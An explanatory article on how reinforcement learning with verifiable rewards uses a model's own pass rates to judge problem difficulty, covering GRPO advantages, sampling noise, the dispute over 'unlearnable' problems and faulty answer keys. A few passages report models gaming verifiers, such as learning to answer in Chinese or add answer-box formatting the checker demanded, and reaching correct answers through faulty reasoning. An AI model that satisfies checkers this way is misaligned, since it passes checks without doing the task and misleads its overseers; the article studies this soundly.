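# Difficulty signals from a model's own pass rates in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

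## What is a difficulty signal taken from the model's own pass rate?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on problems whose answers a program can check. The model attempts a problem, the program marks each attempt right or wrong, and the training system adjusts the model to make attempts like the right ones more likely. Mathematics, programming and formal proof suit the method best because their answers are easy to check and leave little room for dispute.

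In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model learns almost nothing from a problem it always solves or never solves. Developers therefore want to know how hard each problem is for the model they are training. Because the model already attempts every problem several times, they can estimate this by counting how many attempts succeed, which takes little extra computation and needs no human grader or second model. Most of the signal's weaknesses arise because it comes from the same model that training is changing.

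### One training step

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes the training loop stage by stage. We can follow the loop with one small problem, which asks how many three-digit numbers have digits that add up to 5. The answer is 15.

The training system draws a batch of problems that includes this one, and the model being trained writes several separate attempts at it. Researchers call that model the *policy*, meaning a probability distribution over answers to a problem, and each sampled attempt a *rollout*. The rollouts for one problem at one step form a *group* of size G, which is 8 in this example. The rollouts differ because the policy picks each token, or word fragment, partly at random. According to Verma, writing the rollouts takes most of the time in a step because it is the only stage that proceeds token by token.

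A program called the *verifier* then marks the answers. Here it can be a few lines of code that extract the final number and compare it with 15; for a programming task, it would be a suite of tests. If two rollouts end in 15 and six do not, the two score 1 and the six score 0. A rollout that reaches 15 through faulty counting also scores 1, because this verifier checks only the final number.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the training method behind much of this research, compares each rollout's score with the average of its group. With k = 2 correct rollouts out of 8, the average is 0.25, so each correct rollout is 0.75 above it and each wrong one is 0.25 below it. GRPO divides these differences by the spread of the group's scores to get each rollout's *advantage*, which sets how strongly the update raises or lowers that rollout's probability. The system then changes the model's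 weights so that the tokens of the two correct rollouts become somewhat more probable and those of the other six somewhat less, with a cap on how far one step can go. The updated model generates the rollouts for the next batch.

The average of 0.25 in this example is also the share of attempts that succeeded. So plain GRPO already compares every rollout's score with a difficulty measurement taken moments earlier, even though it has no explicit rule about difficulty. If all eight rollouts had been right, or all eight wrong, every score would have equalled the average. Every advantage would then have been zero, and the model would have learned nothing from this *silent group*.

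### Pass rate and measured pass rate

The *pass rate* p is the probability that the current policy solves a given problem. Li, Chen and Lu (2026), in *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, write it for a problem x at training state t as

p_t(x) = Pr[V(x, y) = 1], with the answer y drawn from the policy at state t,

where V is the verifier's mark. They define difficulty as 1 − p_t(x). The subscript t matters, because the formula assigns no difficulty to a problem on its own, only to a problem met by a particular policy at a particular moment.

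*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) explains that training cannot observe p directly, only the *measured pass rate* k/G from a finite number of rollouts. In the example, k/G is 2/8. When G is small, the measured pass rate can differ a good deal from p. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) points out that a problem can cross a difficulty threshold between two measurements even though the model has not changed.

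Here are some invented figures for the digit-sum problem.

| Policy | Correct rollouts out of 8 | Measured pass rate | Use to GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, before training | 0 | 0 | None: silent group |
| The same small model, later in training | 2 | 0.25 | Some signal |
| Larger model, before training | 6 | 0.75 | Some signal |
| The same larger model, later in training | 8 | 1 | None: silent group |

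The problem's wording, answer and number of digits are the same in every row, but judged by pass rate, it is out of reach for one policy and trivial for another.

Real problem sets show the same thing. In *MagicBeanStalk*, Lu, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b 15,470 mathematics problems that another OpenAI model, GPT-5-nano, had failed in at least one rollout. They used eight rollouts per problem and the same length limit, and classed each problem as never, sometimes or always solved. Changing the model moved 32.3% of the problems into a different class. Part of that figure is probably chance, since eight new rollouts from the same model would also have moved some problems near a boundary.

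The pass rate also depends on the response length limit. When Lu and colleagues kept gpt-oss-120b fixed and raised the maximum response from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, the share of problems it never solved fell from 33.1% to 10.6%. They conclude that difficulty depends jointly on the problem, the policy and the response limit.

A pass rate also depends on the information the model is given. *Ignorance or Incompetence?* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces fifteen professional tasks that depend on private conventions, such as an in-house threshold. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 68.0% of its runs with a short document stating the conventions and none without it, although the task instructions were byte-for-byte identical. Qwen3.6-Plus passed 22.7% with the document. The two models ran in different agent software, so the gap between them does not measure the models alone. This hardly matters here,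 because a pass rate always describes the whole setup that produced the attempts.

### Reference difficulty

Difficulty can also mean *reference difficulty*, which is measured by a standard that does not change as the model trains. One such standard is the share of human contestants who solved a problem. Another is the success rate of a panel of frozen models. This resembles item response theory, in which test designers estimate the difficulty of an exam question from the answers of many examinees. For some tasks, a known parameter works, such as the number of digits in a multiplication problem.

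*VERIFY-RL* (2026) shows that the pass rate on a set of problems can change while their reference difficulty stays the same. It sorts problems into five levels by nesting depth, the number of layers of structure inside one another. Before training, the small model Qwen3-1.5B answered 88% of the shallowest problems correctly and 32% of the deepest, so nesting depth did track how hard the problems were for the model. Training raised the model's accuracy on the deepest level to about 68%, though the nesting depth of those problems had not changed.

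A fixed measure of difficulty may not capture what is hard for a particular model. The number of digits, for example, is a poor guide if the model mainly struggles to understand the question. Human judgement can mislead in the same way. In practice, fixed measures and the model's pass rate often roughly agree. In *LILO*, Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025) trained models on problems that the models solved only some of the time, and afterwards counted the reasoning steps in the reference solutions, which had played no part in the selection. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the solutions to the selected problems had few steps at first and more as training went on. The selection rule stayed the same, but as the model improved, the problems it solved only some of the time were ones that took more steps.

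### What makes the signal self-referential

A difficulty signal is self-referential when the policy produces a measurement that affects its own training. That training then changes the policy, which will produce the next measurement.

A signal is self-referential only if the policy produces it, it affects training, and that training changes its later values. A human examiner's grade fails the first condition, and a pass rate that engineers only monitor on a dashboard fails the second. The case is borderline when developers measure pass rates once, before training, and use that ranking throughout. The model's initial ability then shapes the curriculum, but nothing the model learns later can change the curriculum, so there is no feedback loop. Plain GRPO does have a feedback loop, because it computes a new group average at every step.

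Li and colleagues provide evidence for the last link, that training changes the measured pass rates. They ran standard GRPO, with no selection by difficulty, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and measured the same 1,495 problems at successive checkpoints, with 32 attempts per problem. The mean pass rate rose from 0.655 to 0.798. Of the 270 problems that started with pass rates between 0.375 and 0.625, only 56 were in that range at the end. Some of this movement must be noise, since 32 attempts leave an error of several percentage points on any single problem, but such noise would not raise the average over 1,495 problems by 14 points. If a developer had selected those 270 problems as suitably hard, most of the selection would have been out of date by the end of the run.

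The loop can also keep a problem's pass rate at zero. If every attempt in the group fails, the problem contributes nothing to the update, and the next measurement may well be zero again. *POPE* (2026), a paper about learning from hard problems, describes a "pathological feedback loop" in which the model sharpens on easy problems and stops learning on hard ones. Progress on related problems may still raise the pass rate above zero.

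The signal still isn't arbitrary. If a sound verifier marks two out of eight answers correct, those two are correct whatever the policy's state. The policy produces the answers being marked, and so affects how hard the problem appears.

### Four uses of the signal

*Scaling updates.* In the digit-sum example, two of eight rollouts were correct, so each correct one scored 0.75 above the group average. With six correct, each would have scored only 0.25 above it. A correct rollout therefore gets a larger update when successes are rare, and many methods adjust this weighting further.

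Training time spent on silent groups is mostly wasted, and these groups can be common. Lu and colleagues pooled about 78,000 open-source mathematics problems and had gpt-oss-120b attempt each one eight times. Only 12.2% of the problems had both correct and incorrect rollouts. A *curriculum*, a rule for choosing which problems to train on and when, can use measured pass rates to avoid problems that the model always solves or always fails. At each step, LILO, the method of Foster and colleagues, tests the model on a pool of candidate problems and keeps those with the highest *learnability*, p(1 − p). This is the variance of a right-or-wrong score, which is largest when the model succeeds half the time.

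*Rewarding problem writers.* In self-play, a *proposer* writes problems and a *solver* attempts them. The same model may play both roles. The solver's pass rate helps set the proposer's reward, usually so that problems of medium difficulty receive the highest reward. The pass rate therefore affects which problems the proposer writes.

When the correct answer is unknown, a training system can treat the most common answer among the rollouts as correct. This answer is called a *pseudo-label*. In the digit-sum example, if five of the six wrong rollouts gave 21, the count one gets by forgetting that a three-digit number cannot begin with zero, then 21 would be the majority answer. The system would reward those five rollouts, mark the two that found 15 as wrong, and record a pass rate of 5/8 instead of the true 2/8. The recorded rate would measure how often the policy's answers agree with each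 other rather than how often they are correct.

Training systems can combine these uses. For instance, a system can use the same eight rollouts to select problems and then to scale the update, so an error in the pass count affects both steps.

### Earlier forms of the idea

Ordering lessons by difficulty is much older than language models. *A Survey on Curriculum Learning* (Wang, Chen and Zhu, 2020) traces the practice in machine learning to work by Selfridge and colleagues, who trained a controller to balance a pole on a moving cart. Training began with long, light poles and moved on to shorter, heavier ones. Bengio and colleagues named the approach curriculum learning in 2009. In both cases the designers knew beforehand which examples were easy, so the order was based on reference difficulty.

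In 2010 Kumar, Packer and Koller, in *Self-Paced Learning for Latent Variable Models*, objected that such rankings are often unavailable, and that what looks easy to a person may not be easy for the algorithm. They used the model's own fit instead. In each round the algorithm trained only on examples whose current error fell below a threshold, then measured the errors again and relaxed the threshold, until every example was included. This is already the loop described above, but with a preference for easy examples. Wang and colleagues classify the approach as an automatic curriculum, as opposed to one a designer fixes in advance. Graves (2017), in *Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks*, chose tasks by the network's learning progress, for example how quickly its prediction accuracy was rising. This rewards change in performance, whereas a pass rate records only its level.

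The closest precursor to today's pass-rate filters comes from robotics. In *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot to reach any position in a space, with a reward only on arrival. At first, most positions were too far away for the robot to earn any reward, and it soon had nothing left to learn from the near ones. They therefore defined "goals of intermediate difficulty" as those the current policy reached with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9, which they estimated from the fraction of successes in the latest round of training. A second network learned to generate new goals of this kind. Any lower limit under 0.25 and any upper limit above 0.75 gave much the same result.

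*Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play* (Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues, 2017) describes an early method that rewards an agent for choosing tasks of suitable difficulty. It splits one agent into two policies, Alice and Bob. Alice sets a task by carrying out a series of actions, which Bob must then undo or repeat. Bob's reward falls with the time he takes, t_B. Alice's reward is proportional to max(0, t_B − t_A), where t_A is her own time, so she gains by finding tasks that are quick for her and slow for him. As Bob improves, old tasks stop earning her a reward and she has to find new ones. Held and colleagues had suggested that this arrangement was inherently unstable. Sukhbaatar and colleagues replied that the analysis relied on a sudden jump in Bob's policy, which they thought unlikely in practice.

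## How well do a few attempts measure difficulty?

Eight attempts give only a rough estimate of a pass rate. If the model solves a problem with probability p and its attempts are independent, the number of correct rollouts k follows a binomial distribution, as the number of heads does in eight tosses of a weighted coin. The measured pass rate k/8 then has a standard deviation, or typical distance from p, of

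√(p(1 − p) / 8).

This comes to 0.11 for p = 0.1 and 0.18 for p = 0.5. So for a problem that the model solves one time in ten, the typical error is as large as the pass rate itself. The full spread looks like this:

| Correct rollouts out of 8 | Measured pass rate | Chance if p = 0.1 | Chance if p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 43% | 0.4% |
| 1 | 0.125 | 38% | 3% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 15% | 11% |
| 3 | 0.375 | 3% | 22% |
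| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5% | 27% |
| 5 or more | 0.625 or more | under 0.1% | 36% |

If a model solves a problem half the time, its measured pass rate will be 0.25 or less, or 0.75 or more, in 29% of groups of 8 rollouts. The error shrinks only with the square root of the number of rollouts, so halving it takes 32 rollouts instead of 8.

### Crossing a threshold by chance

Many researchers turn the estimated pass rate into a difficulty label. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), for example, calls a problem hard if all eight rollouts fail, easy if all eight succeed, and medium otherwise. A problem with a true pass rate of 0.1 would be labeled hard 43% of the time and medium 57% of the time, so labeling it twice with the same model would give different labels about half the time. All eight attempts would still fail 17% of the time at a pass rate of 0.2,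 and about 5% of the time at 0.31. Eight failures therefore suggest that the pass rate is below about 0.3, but they are poor evidence that the model cannot solve the problem.

Problems far from the boundary are rarely mislabeled. If the model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, eight rollouts will nearly always produce no correct answer. A set of labels therefore looks more reliable when fewer of its problems lie near the boundary.

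*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) compares pass rates from two separate blocks of eight rollouts. The pass rates are for rubric criteria (the separate requirements on a marking checklist) rather than whole problems, but they are calculated the same way. Across all criteria, the two blocks' pass rates correlated at 0.94 to 0.96. Among the criteria that the paper classes as uncertain, the correlation was only about 0.71, and the majority verdict changed between blocks for 26% to 32% of them. Since training methods mostly select problems of middling difficulty, the lower correlation is probably the better guide to how reliable pass rates will be for that purpose.

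### How many rollouts does a stable label need?

Chakma, Sakib and colleagues studied this question in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, using Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, and 1,023 problems from the MATH set. They called a problem hard if its measured pass rate was at most 0.1. With eight rollouts, one success gives a pass rate of 0.125, so "hard" again means that no rollout was correct.

They compared pairs of labellings by *Jaccard agreement*, which is the number of problems on both hard lists divided by the number on at least one. Identical lists score 1, and lists with no problems in common score 0. For example, two lists of 100 problems that share 77 score 77/123, or 0.63.

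The expected agreement follows from the binomial distribution. Let q be the probability that a given problem gets the hard label from N rollouts. Two independent labellings will both include it with probability q², and at least one will include it with probability 2q − q². Averaging over all the problems gives

J = average of q² ÷ average of (2q − q²).

For a problem with p = 0.1 and eight rollouts, q is 0.43, and a collection containing only such problems would have an agreement of just 0.27. Problems that the model almost never solves have a q close to 1 and raise the agreement. The formula requires the distribution of true pass rates, which Chakma and colleagues estimated from 128 rollouts per problem, using a method that allows for the noise remaining in those measurements.

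| Rollouts per problem | Predicted agreement | Measured agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.632 | – |
| 16 | 0.727 | – |
| 32 | 0.800 | 0.798 |
| 40 | 0.813 | 0.845 |
| 64 | 0.840 | 0.874 |
| 128 | 0.876 | 0.877 |
| 242 | 0.90 (projected) | – |
| 2,111 | 0.95 (projected) | – |

The rows for 40 and 64 rollouts are the best test, because the researchers fixed those predictions before generating the rollouts. Both measurements fell within the predicted intervals, about 0.03 above the central predictions. A similar check on GSM8K, with 64 rollouts, gave 0.825 against a prediction of 0.830. The figures for 242 and 2,111 rollouts extrapolate beyond the data, and Chakma and colleagues advise against relying on them without further measurement.

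These numbers don't carry over directly to another model, problem set or threshold. For example, a set with few problems near the threshold would need fewer rollouts. Agreement also doesn't rise smoothly with the number of rollouts. Predicted agreement is slightly lower for 19 rollouts (0.723) than for 10 (0.742), because in both cases a problem counts as hard if at most one rollout is correct, and one success in 19 is a stricter limit than one in 10.

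How the rollouts are used also matters. Chakma and colleagues compared two ways of using 128 rollouts per problem. When they pooled all 128 into one estimate, two such labellings agreed at 0.877. When they split the 128 into four blocks of 32 and labelled a problem hard only if it was hard in every block, agreement dropped to 0.791. The cut-off was equivalent in both cases, at 12 correct out of 128 or 3 out of 32.

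For example, a problem with p = 0.08 is below the threshold, and the pooled estimate correctly labels it hard 78% of the time. A single block of 32 does so 75% of the time, but the unanimity rule requires all four blocks to label it hard, which happens only 31% of the time. The rule reduces each block's count to a yes or no before combining the results, so it can't take into account that, say, three blocks were well under the limit and the fourth was one success over. It therefore favours problems with pass rates close to zero, and adding more blocks makes this worse.

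### The "unlearnable" problems

This flaw affects a recent claim in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (Chen, He and Zhao, 2026) that a model does not improve on many hard problems even though it sometimes solves them during training. That would be surprising, because GRPO should make those correct rollouts more likely.

They began with problems that a model solved less than 10% of the time before training. They set aside those for which the model never produced a correct rollout during training, and called a remaining problem unlearnable if the trained model still solved it less than 10% of the time in 32 attempts. To reduce noise, they ran the training three times and kept only the problems that qualified in every run. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, 30.2% of the hard problems were unlearnable and 25.6% were learnable. Another 23.5% had no correct rollout in at least one run.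 The remaining fifth or so presumably changed category between runs. The unlearnable share was 21.9% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 16.7% for Qwen2.5-3B.

Chen and colleagues then tried to make these problems learnable. They replayed earlier successes so that each group contained one correct rollout and seven wrong ones. They also tried groups of 64 rollouts, fine-tuning on correct solutions from another model, and looser limits on the size of each update. None of these changes closed the gap with the learnable problems. They concluded that the model represents these problems badly in a way that reinforcement learning can hardly repair. They acknowledged that their threshold was a practical tool and that some problems would lie near the boundary.

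Chakma and colleagues repeated the experiment with five training runs of the smallest model. They measured every problem 128 times at one fixed checkpoint, which gave 292 candidates with pass rates of at most 0.1, and applied different rules to the same candidates:

| Rule for the "unlearnable" set | Problems selected |
|---|---|
| Drop a problem if any of the five runs never rewarded it (the published rule) | 74 |
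| Use one training run alone | 145 to 150 |
| Drop a problem only if all five runs never rewarded it | 228 |

So the choice of rule changed the size of the set by a factor of three, while the choice of training run hardly changed it. The two halves of the published rule also conflict. The first requires every run to label a problem hard, which favours problems with a pass rate near zero. The second removes problems that never earned a reward, which are mostly the same ones. With enough runs, almost nothing would remain. Never earning a reward is also weak evidence that a problem is impossible. The rule excluded 218 problems for this reason, and the model solved 116 of them at least once in the later 128 attempts.

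Of the problems that all five runs labelled hard, 98% were below the threshold in the deeper measurement, but this list left out 46% of the problems that were below it. Resampling alone accounts for about four-fifths of the apparent disagreement between runs, since labels from differently trained models agreed at 0.751 with 32 rollouts and repeated labels from one unchanged model agreed at only 0.798.

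Chakma and colleagues followed the problems on Chen and colleagues' published lists through new training runs and also found slow learning on the supposedly unlearnable ones. Per 100 training steps, the average reward on these problems rose by 0.042, roughly a third of the 0.112 rise on the learnable problems. The rise on the easy problems was 0.380. Separate tests with 256 rollouts per problem confirmed that the model was improving on the supposedly unlearnable problems, as its pass rate on them rose by 12 to 13 percentage points in every run.

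Chakma and colleagues used fewer training problems than the original runs and limited responses to 1,024 tokens instead of 5,120. Their result therefore does not show how fast performance on the same problems improved in the original runs, but it makes "slow to learn" a safer description than "unlearnable".

Sampling error also affected the proposed explanation that unlearnable problems have bad representations. Chen and colleagues had compared problems by their gradients, the direction in which each problem's correct rollouts push the model's weights. They found that the gradients of unlearnable problems were unusually unlike those of other problems, and took this as a sign of bad representations. However, each gradient is an average over correct rollouts, and hard problems yield few of them. In the new data, the median was 8 for unlearnable problems and 65 for easy ones. An average over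 fewer rollouts is noisier, which makes it less similar to any other gradient. Gradients within the easy group were 2.3 times as similar to one another as those within the unlearnable group. When Chakma and colleagues used 11 correct rollouts for every problem, the ratio fell to 1.5. Only 28 of the 71 unlearnable problems in this comparison had enough correct rollouts to qualify, and those were the easier ones, so 1.5 is not a corrected figure for the whole group. The cause of the remaining difference is unknown.

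### Do unstable labels harm training?

Wrongly labelling some problems as hard may not do much harm. Chakma and colleagues trained one set of models without the problems that all five earlier runs had labelled hard, about a fifth of the total, and another set without the problems that at least one run had labelled hard, about two-fifths. They estimated that the smaller cut removed 5.0% of the groups that GRPO could have learned from and the larger cut removed 27.6%. Yet accuracy on 500 new problems was 31.2% after the smaller cut and 31.0% after the larger one, and accuracy on another 2,000 problems was 45.0% after both.

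The experiment was too weak to show that the two filters are equivalent, because it was designed to detect differences of about 0.9 points or more. It does suggest that the list of hard problems can change a lot without changing the trained model much, at least for one small model and 120 training steps. That seems plausible to the extent that the disputed problems are similar and lie near the threshold. The exact list matters more in research that draws conclusions about particular problems, as in the argument over unlearnability.

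Sampling only until a problem's difficulty label is clear can produce steadier labels with fewer rollouts. Chakma and colleagues tried a rule that used between 8 and 64 rollouts per problem, depending on how decisive the results were so far. It needed 20.3 rollouts on average instead of a fixed 32, and its disagreement with a measurement based on many more rollouts fell from 6.7% to 4.9%. Final accuracy again changed by less than a point.

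### Errors that more attempts cannot fix

More rollouts reduce sampling error, but they don't reduce other errors, such as a mistake in the answer key. Suppose the key for the digit-sum problem wrongly gives 21, the count that includes numbers with a leading zero. A model that always finds the true answer, 15, will fail every attempt, whether it makes 8 or 8,000, while a model that always makes the leading-zero mistake will have a perfect pass rate.

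Faulty tests do the same to programming problems, and they can be common among problems that look hard. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports an audit of the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed in this widely used software benchmark. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions. The benchmark had already been checked once to remove impossible tasks. The share of faulty problems in a given training set could be higher or lower.

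Low pass rates can also help auditors find such faults. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* describes a later audit of SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks. An automated pipeline examined the models' attempts and failure traces to flag tasks that were likely flawed.

Faulty problems become concentrated among the hard ones partly because the model learns to solve sound problems but keeps failing those with wrong answer keys. Suppose 20 of 1,000 training problems have wrong answer keys that the model never matches. If the model also fails 300 sound problems, the faulty ones make up about 6% of those it never solves. If it later learns to solve all but 30 of the sound ones, the same 20 faulty problems make up 40%. A rule that favours hard problems will then select the faulty ones more and more often.

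Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report*, describe a similar experience training a small reasoning model. When progress stalled, they could usually trace it to prompts that were too easy, prompts that were effectively impossible within the rollout budget, or faults in the data or verifier that made a shortcut easier than reasoning. They also found that small verifier errors and incomplete tests mattered more as the model approached the ceiling of its training problems. They do not report how often each cause occurred.

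Still, a developer who discarded every problem with no successes would lose many sound ones, as the later successes on unrewarded problems show.

Studies disagree about how much wrong labels damage training. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that accuracy stayed close to normal in most settings when up to 30% of labels were wrong. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports measurable losses at 20% to 30% and no safe level. Part of the disagreement may be over what counts as a small loss. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier errors, reports that wrong labels drawn from the model's own mistakes lowered scores across five mathematics benchmarks by 1.5 points when they made up 10% of the labels, and by 9.8 points when they made up all of them.

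In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, the experimenters replaced correct answers with the wrong answer the model gave most often. When they trained a Llama model on MATH this way, its training reward followed almost the same curve however many answers they had corrupted, because the model was learning to give the wrong ones. Its accuracy on the test problems fell once half or more of the answers were wrong. For measuring difficulty, this is more worrying than the average loss, because anyone watching only the pass rates would have seen the training problems becoming easier as usual.

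Verifiers can also be too strict about form. *Checking the Checkers* mentions models that learned to answer in Chinese because the checker rejected English, and others that learned to add the answer-box formatting that a mathematics checker required. In such cases, the pass rate rises partly because the model learns what the checker accepts.

### Length limits and missing knowledge

The response length limit made a large difference to gpt-oss-120b's pass rates, but its effect varies a lot. When Chakma and colleagues raised the limit from 1,024 to 5,120 tokens for Qwen2.5-0.5B, the share of truncated responses fell from 9.6% to 3.2%, but the list of hard problems changed no more than it did between two measurements at the same limit. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, however, 79% of responses contained no readable answer under the short limit, and two-thirds of the problems were classed as hard, mostly because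 of the limit. Checking the share of truncated responses before trusting a low pass rate takes little extra work, since the rollouts already exist.

Missing information is harder to spot. The tasks used by Tian and colleagues relied on private conventions, such as a baseline denominator of 235 instead of 240. A capable model that does not have this information can produce a reasonable answer and still fail every time. On one task, the researchers also supplied a plausible document with the wrong conventions, and the model failed all five runs. Better reasoning could not have supplied the facts it was missing. The pass rate of zero was accurate, but a developer would be wrong to conclude from it that the model needed more practice on the task.

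### Right answers for the wrong reasons

High pass rates can mislead too. On a question with four options, random guessing succeeds a quarter of the time, and 90% of groups of eight attempts will contain at least one correct answer. A question the model knows nothing about can therefore have the same pass rate as a reasonably challenging one. A model may also have been trained on a problem and its answer earlier, in which case it can score eight out of eight and still fail when someone changes the numbers.

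Even in open-ended mathematics, a model can reach the correct answer by luck. Chen and colleagues describe a model that was asked for the volume of a three-dimensional region, which is 32. The model wrongly described the region as a square, computed an area of 256, and multiplied it by one-eighth based on a confused argument about unit cubes. This gave 32, which the verifier marked correct. Chen and colleagues also had GPT-5-mini grade the reasoning in rollouts with correct final answers. Rollouts on unlearnable problems scored well below those on learnable ones, and the gap widened during training. This may help explain the slow progress, since rewarding a lucky argument does little to teach a method that works on other problems. Chakma and colleagues could not test the idea because they had not stored the text of their training rollouts.

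### Do different measures of difficulty agree?

Human ratings and visible properties of a problem, which developers might prefer if pass rates are noisy and sometimes wrong, often rank problems differently than pass rates do. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) compares human-based measures with difficulty scores calculated from many models' results using item response theory. It uses rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put the problems in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. On most datasets the correlation was close to zero or only slightly positive. It was weakly positive throughout on ARC, a set of school science questions, and mostly absent or negative on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

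Human and model difficulty overlap more on word puzzles. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch puzzles, each item had three human judgments, and models generally did better on items where more of these were correct. Aya Expanse 32B, for example, solved 17.8% of the items with no correct judgments and 46.8% of those with three. But GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 items with no correct judgments. The researchers examined these items by hand and found no single cause.

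Which problems are hard also varies from model to model. Across 58 puzzles in *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), the rank correlation between pairs of models averaged 0.46, while the models' correlations with human difficulty ranged from 0.28 to 0.42. Models may therefore share some difficulties that people do not, but the figures are not strictly comparable because the paper compares models with each other on whole puzzles and with humans on single words. Even with a correlation of 0.46, problems that are hard for one model can be easy for another, which limits how far a developer can rely on pass rates measured on a different model.

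The choice of measure can also affect training. In *What Makes a Good Curriculum?*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sorted the same 20,000 mathematics problems by several measures, including the number of reasoning steps, the complexity of the symbols, the model's pass rate and its uncertainty about each word. They trained models on worked solutions in each order, using supervised training instead of reinforcement learning. When the problems were sorted by reasoning steps, Llama3.1-8B scored 70.9% on GSM8K with the hardest first and 60.4% with the easiest first. When they were sorted by symbol complexity, it scored about 65% either way. With 512 test problems per benchmark, many of the smaller differences in the results could be chance, but a gap of ten points probably is not. Replacing the pass rate with a fixed rating would remove the sampling noise, but it would also change which problems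 count as hard, and possibly what the model learns from them.

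## How does the pass rate set the size of each update?

GRPO uses the pass rate even if a developer selects problems by some other measure. The number of correct rollouts in a group determines how much each rollout counts and how much the group as a whole changes the model.

### From advantages to an update

GRPO gives rollout i the advantage

A_i = (R_i − μ) / σ,

where R_i is the rollout's score, μ is the group's average score and σ is the standard deviation of the group's scores. With k correct rollouts out of G, the average is k/G. Because every score is 0 or 1, the standard deviation also depends only on k and G:

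σ = √(k(G − k)) / G.

If one rollout in eight is correct, the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, is 0.33. The correct rollout's reward is 0.875 above the average, so its advantage is 2.65, and each wrong rollout has an advantage of −0.38. If four of the eight are correct, the advantage is 1 for each correct rollout and −1 for each wrong one.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, worked out what these advantages add up to. Every rollout has a gradient, the direction in which to change the model's weights to make that rollout more likely. Let s₊ be the average gradient of the correct rollouts and s₋ that of the wrong ones. GRPO multiplies each rollout's gradient by its advantage and averages over the group:

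update = (1/G) × [k × (1 − μ)/σ × s₊ − (G − k) × (μ/σ) × s₋].

Since μ = k/G, both k(1 − μ) and (G − k)μ equal k(G − k)/G, which is Gσ². The update therefore simplifies to

update = σ (s₊ − s₋).

The difference s₊ − s₋ points towards the correct rollouts and away from the wrong ones, and σ scales the step. The identity is exact for any model and group size, as long as the scores are 0 or 1. It describes the first update after sampling, before GRPO's cap on step size has any effect.

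In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed a variant called Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which doesn't divide by σ. It also doesn't divide by response length, but that doesn't matter here. Without the division by σ, every advantage is σ times its value in GRPO, so the update becomes σ²(s₊ − s₋).

| Correct rollouts out of 8 | GRPO advantage, correct rollout | GRPO advantage, wrong rollout | GRPO multiplier (σ) | Dr. GRPO multiplier (σ²) |
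|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 0.58 | −1.73 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 | 0.11 |

### Which problems does GRPO favour?

People often describe GRPO as favouring very hard and very easy problems. Verma, for example, writes that the formula gives the strongest signal on problems the model almost always passes or almost always fails, and a much weaker one on problems with mixed results. This is true of single rollouts. A lone correct rollout in a group of eight has an advantage of 2.65, compared with 1 for a correct rollout in a group where half are correct. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) reports an advantage of 3.87 for a lone correct rollout in a group of 16.

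A group with one success in eight rollouts has a smaller total advantage than an evenly split group. The success has a large advantage, but the seven failures have small ones, so the absolute values add up to 5.3, compared with 8 for a group with four successes. The multiplier in the table is also smaller for one success (0.33) than for four (0.50).

Both GRPO and Dr. GRPO give the largest multiplier to groups split evenly between successes and failures, but the multiplier shrinks less under GRPO as groups become lopsided. Going from four successes to one cuts it by 34% under GRPO and by 56% under Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by σ. Liu, Chen and colleagues are comparing GRPO with an update that lacks this division when they say it has a "question-level difficulty bias" towards problems that are too easy or too hard.

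The length of the update depends on the length of s₊ − s₋ as well as on the multiplier, although Bay and Yearick describe the multiplier alone as the length. When only one rollout succeeds, s₊ comes from that rollout alone, so its peculiarities aren't averaged out. In every mixed group, the squares of GRPO's eight advantages add up to 8, so all these groups would produce updates of the same length if the eight gradients were equally long and pointed in unrelated directions. The multiplier is a better guide to the size of the part of the update that would recur if the model attempted the problem again.

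### Two objectives

The division by σ also changes what training maximises. Suppose the groups are large, so that σ² is close to p(1 − p), and s₊ and s₋ are close to their true averages. The gradient of the pass rate itself is p × s₊, since only correct rollouts add to the pass rate. The probabilities of all possible rollouts must sum to one, so their gradients average to zero:

p × s₊ + (1 − p) × s₋ = 0.

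Combining the two gives

gradient of p = p(1 − p)(s₊ − s₋).

This is the Dr. GRPO update, so Dr. GRPO increases p, the accuracy on each problem. GRPO multiplies this update by 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is the slope of 2 arcsin(√p), so GRPO increases 2 arcsin(√p) instead. Bay and Yearick credit this result to Thrampoulidis and colleagues.

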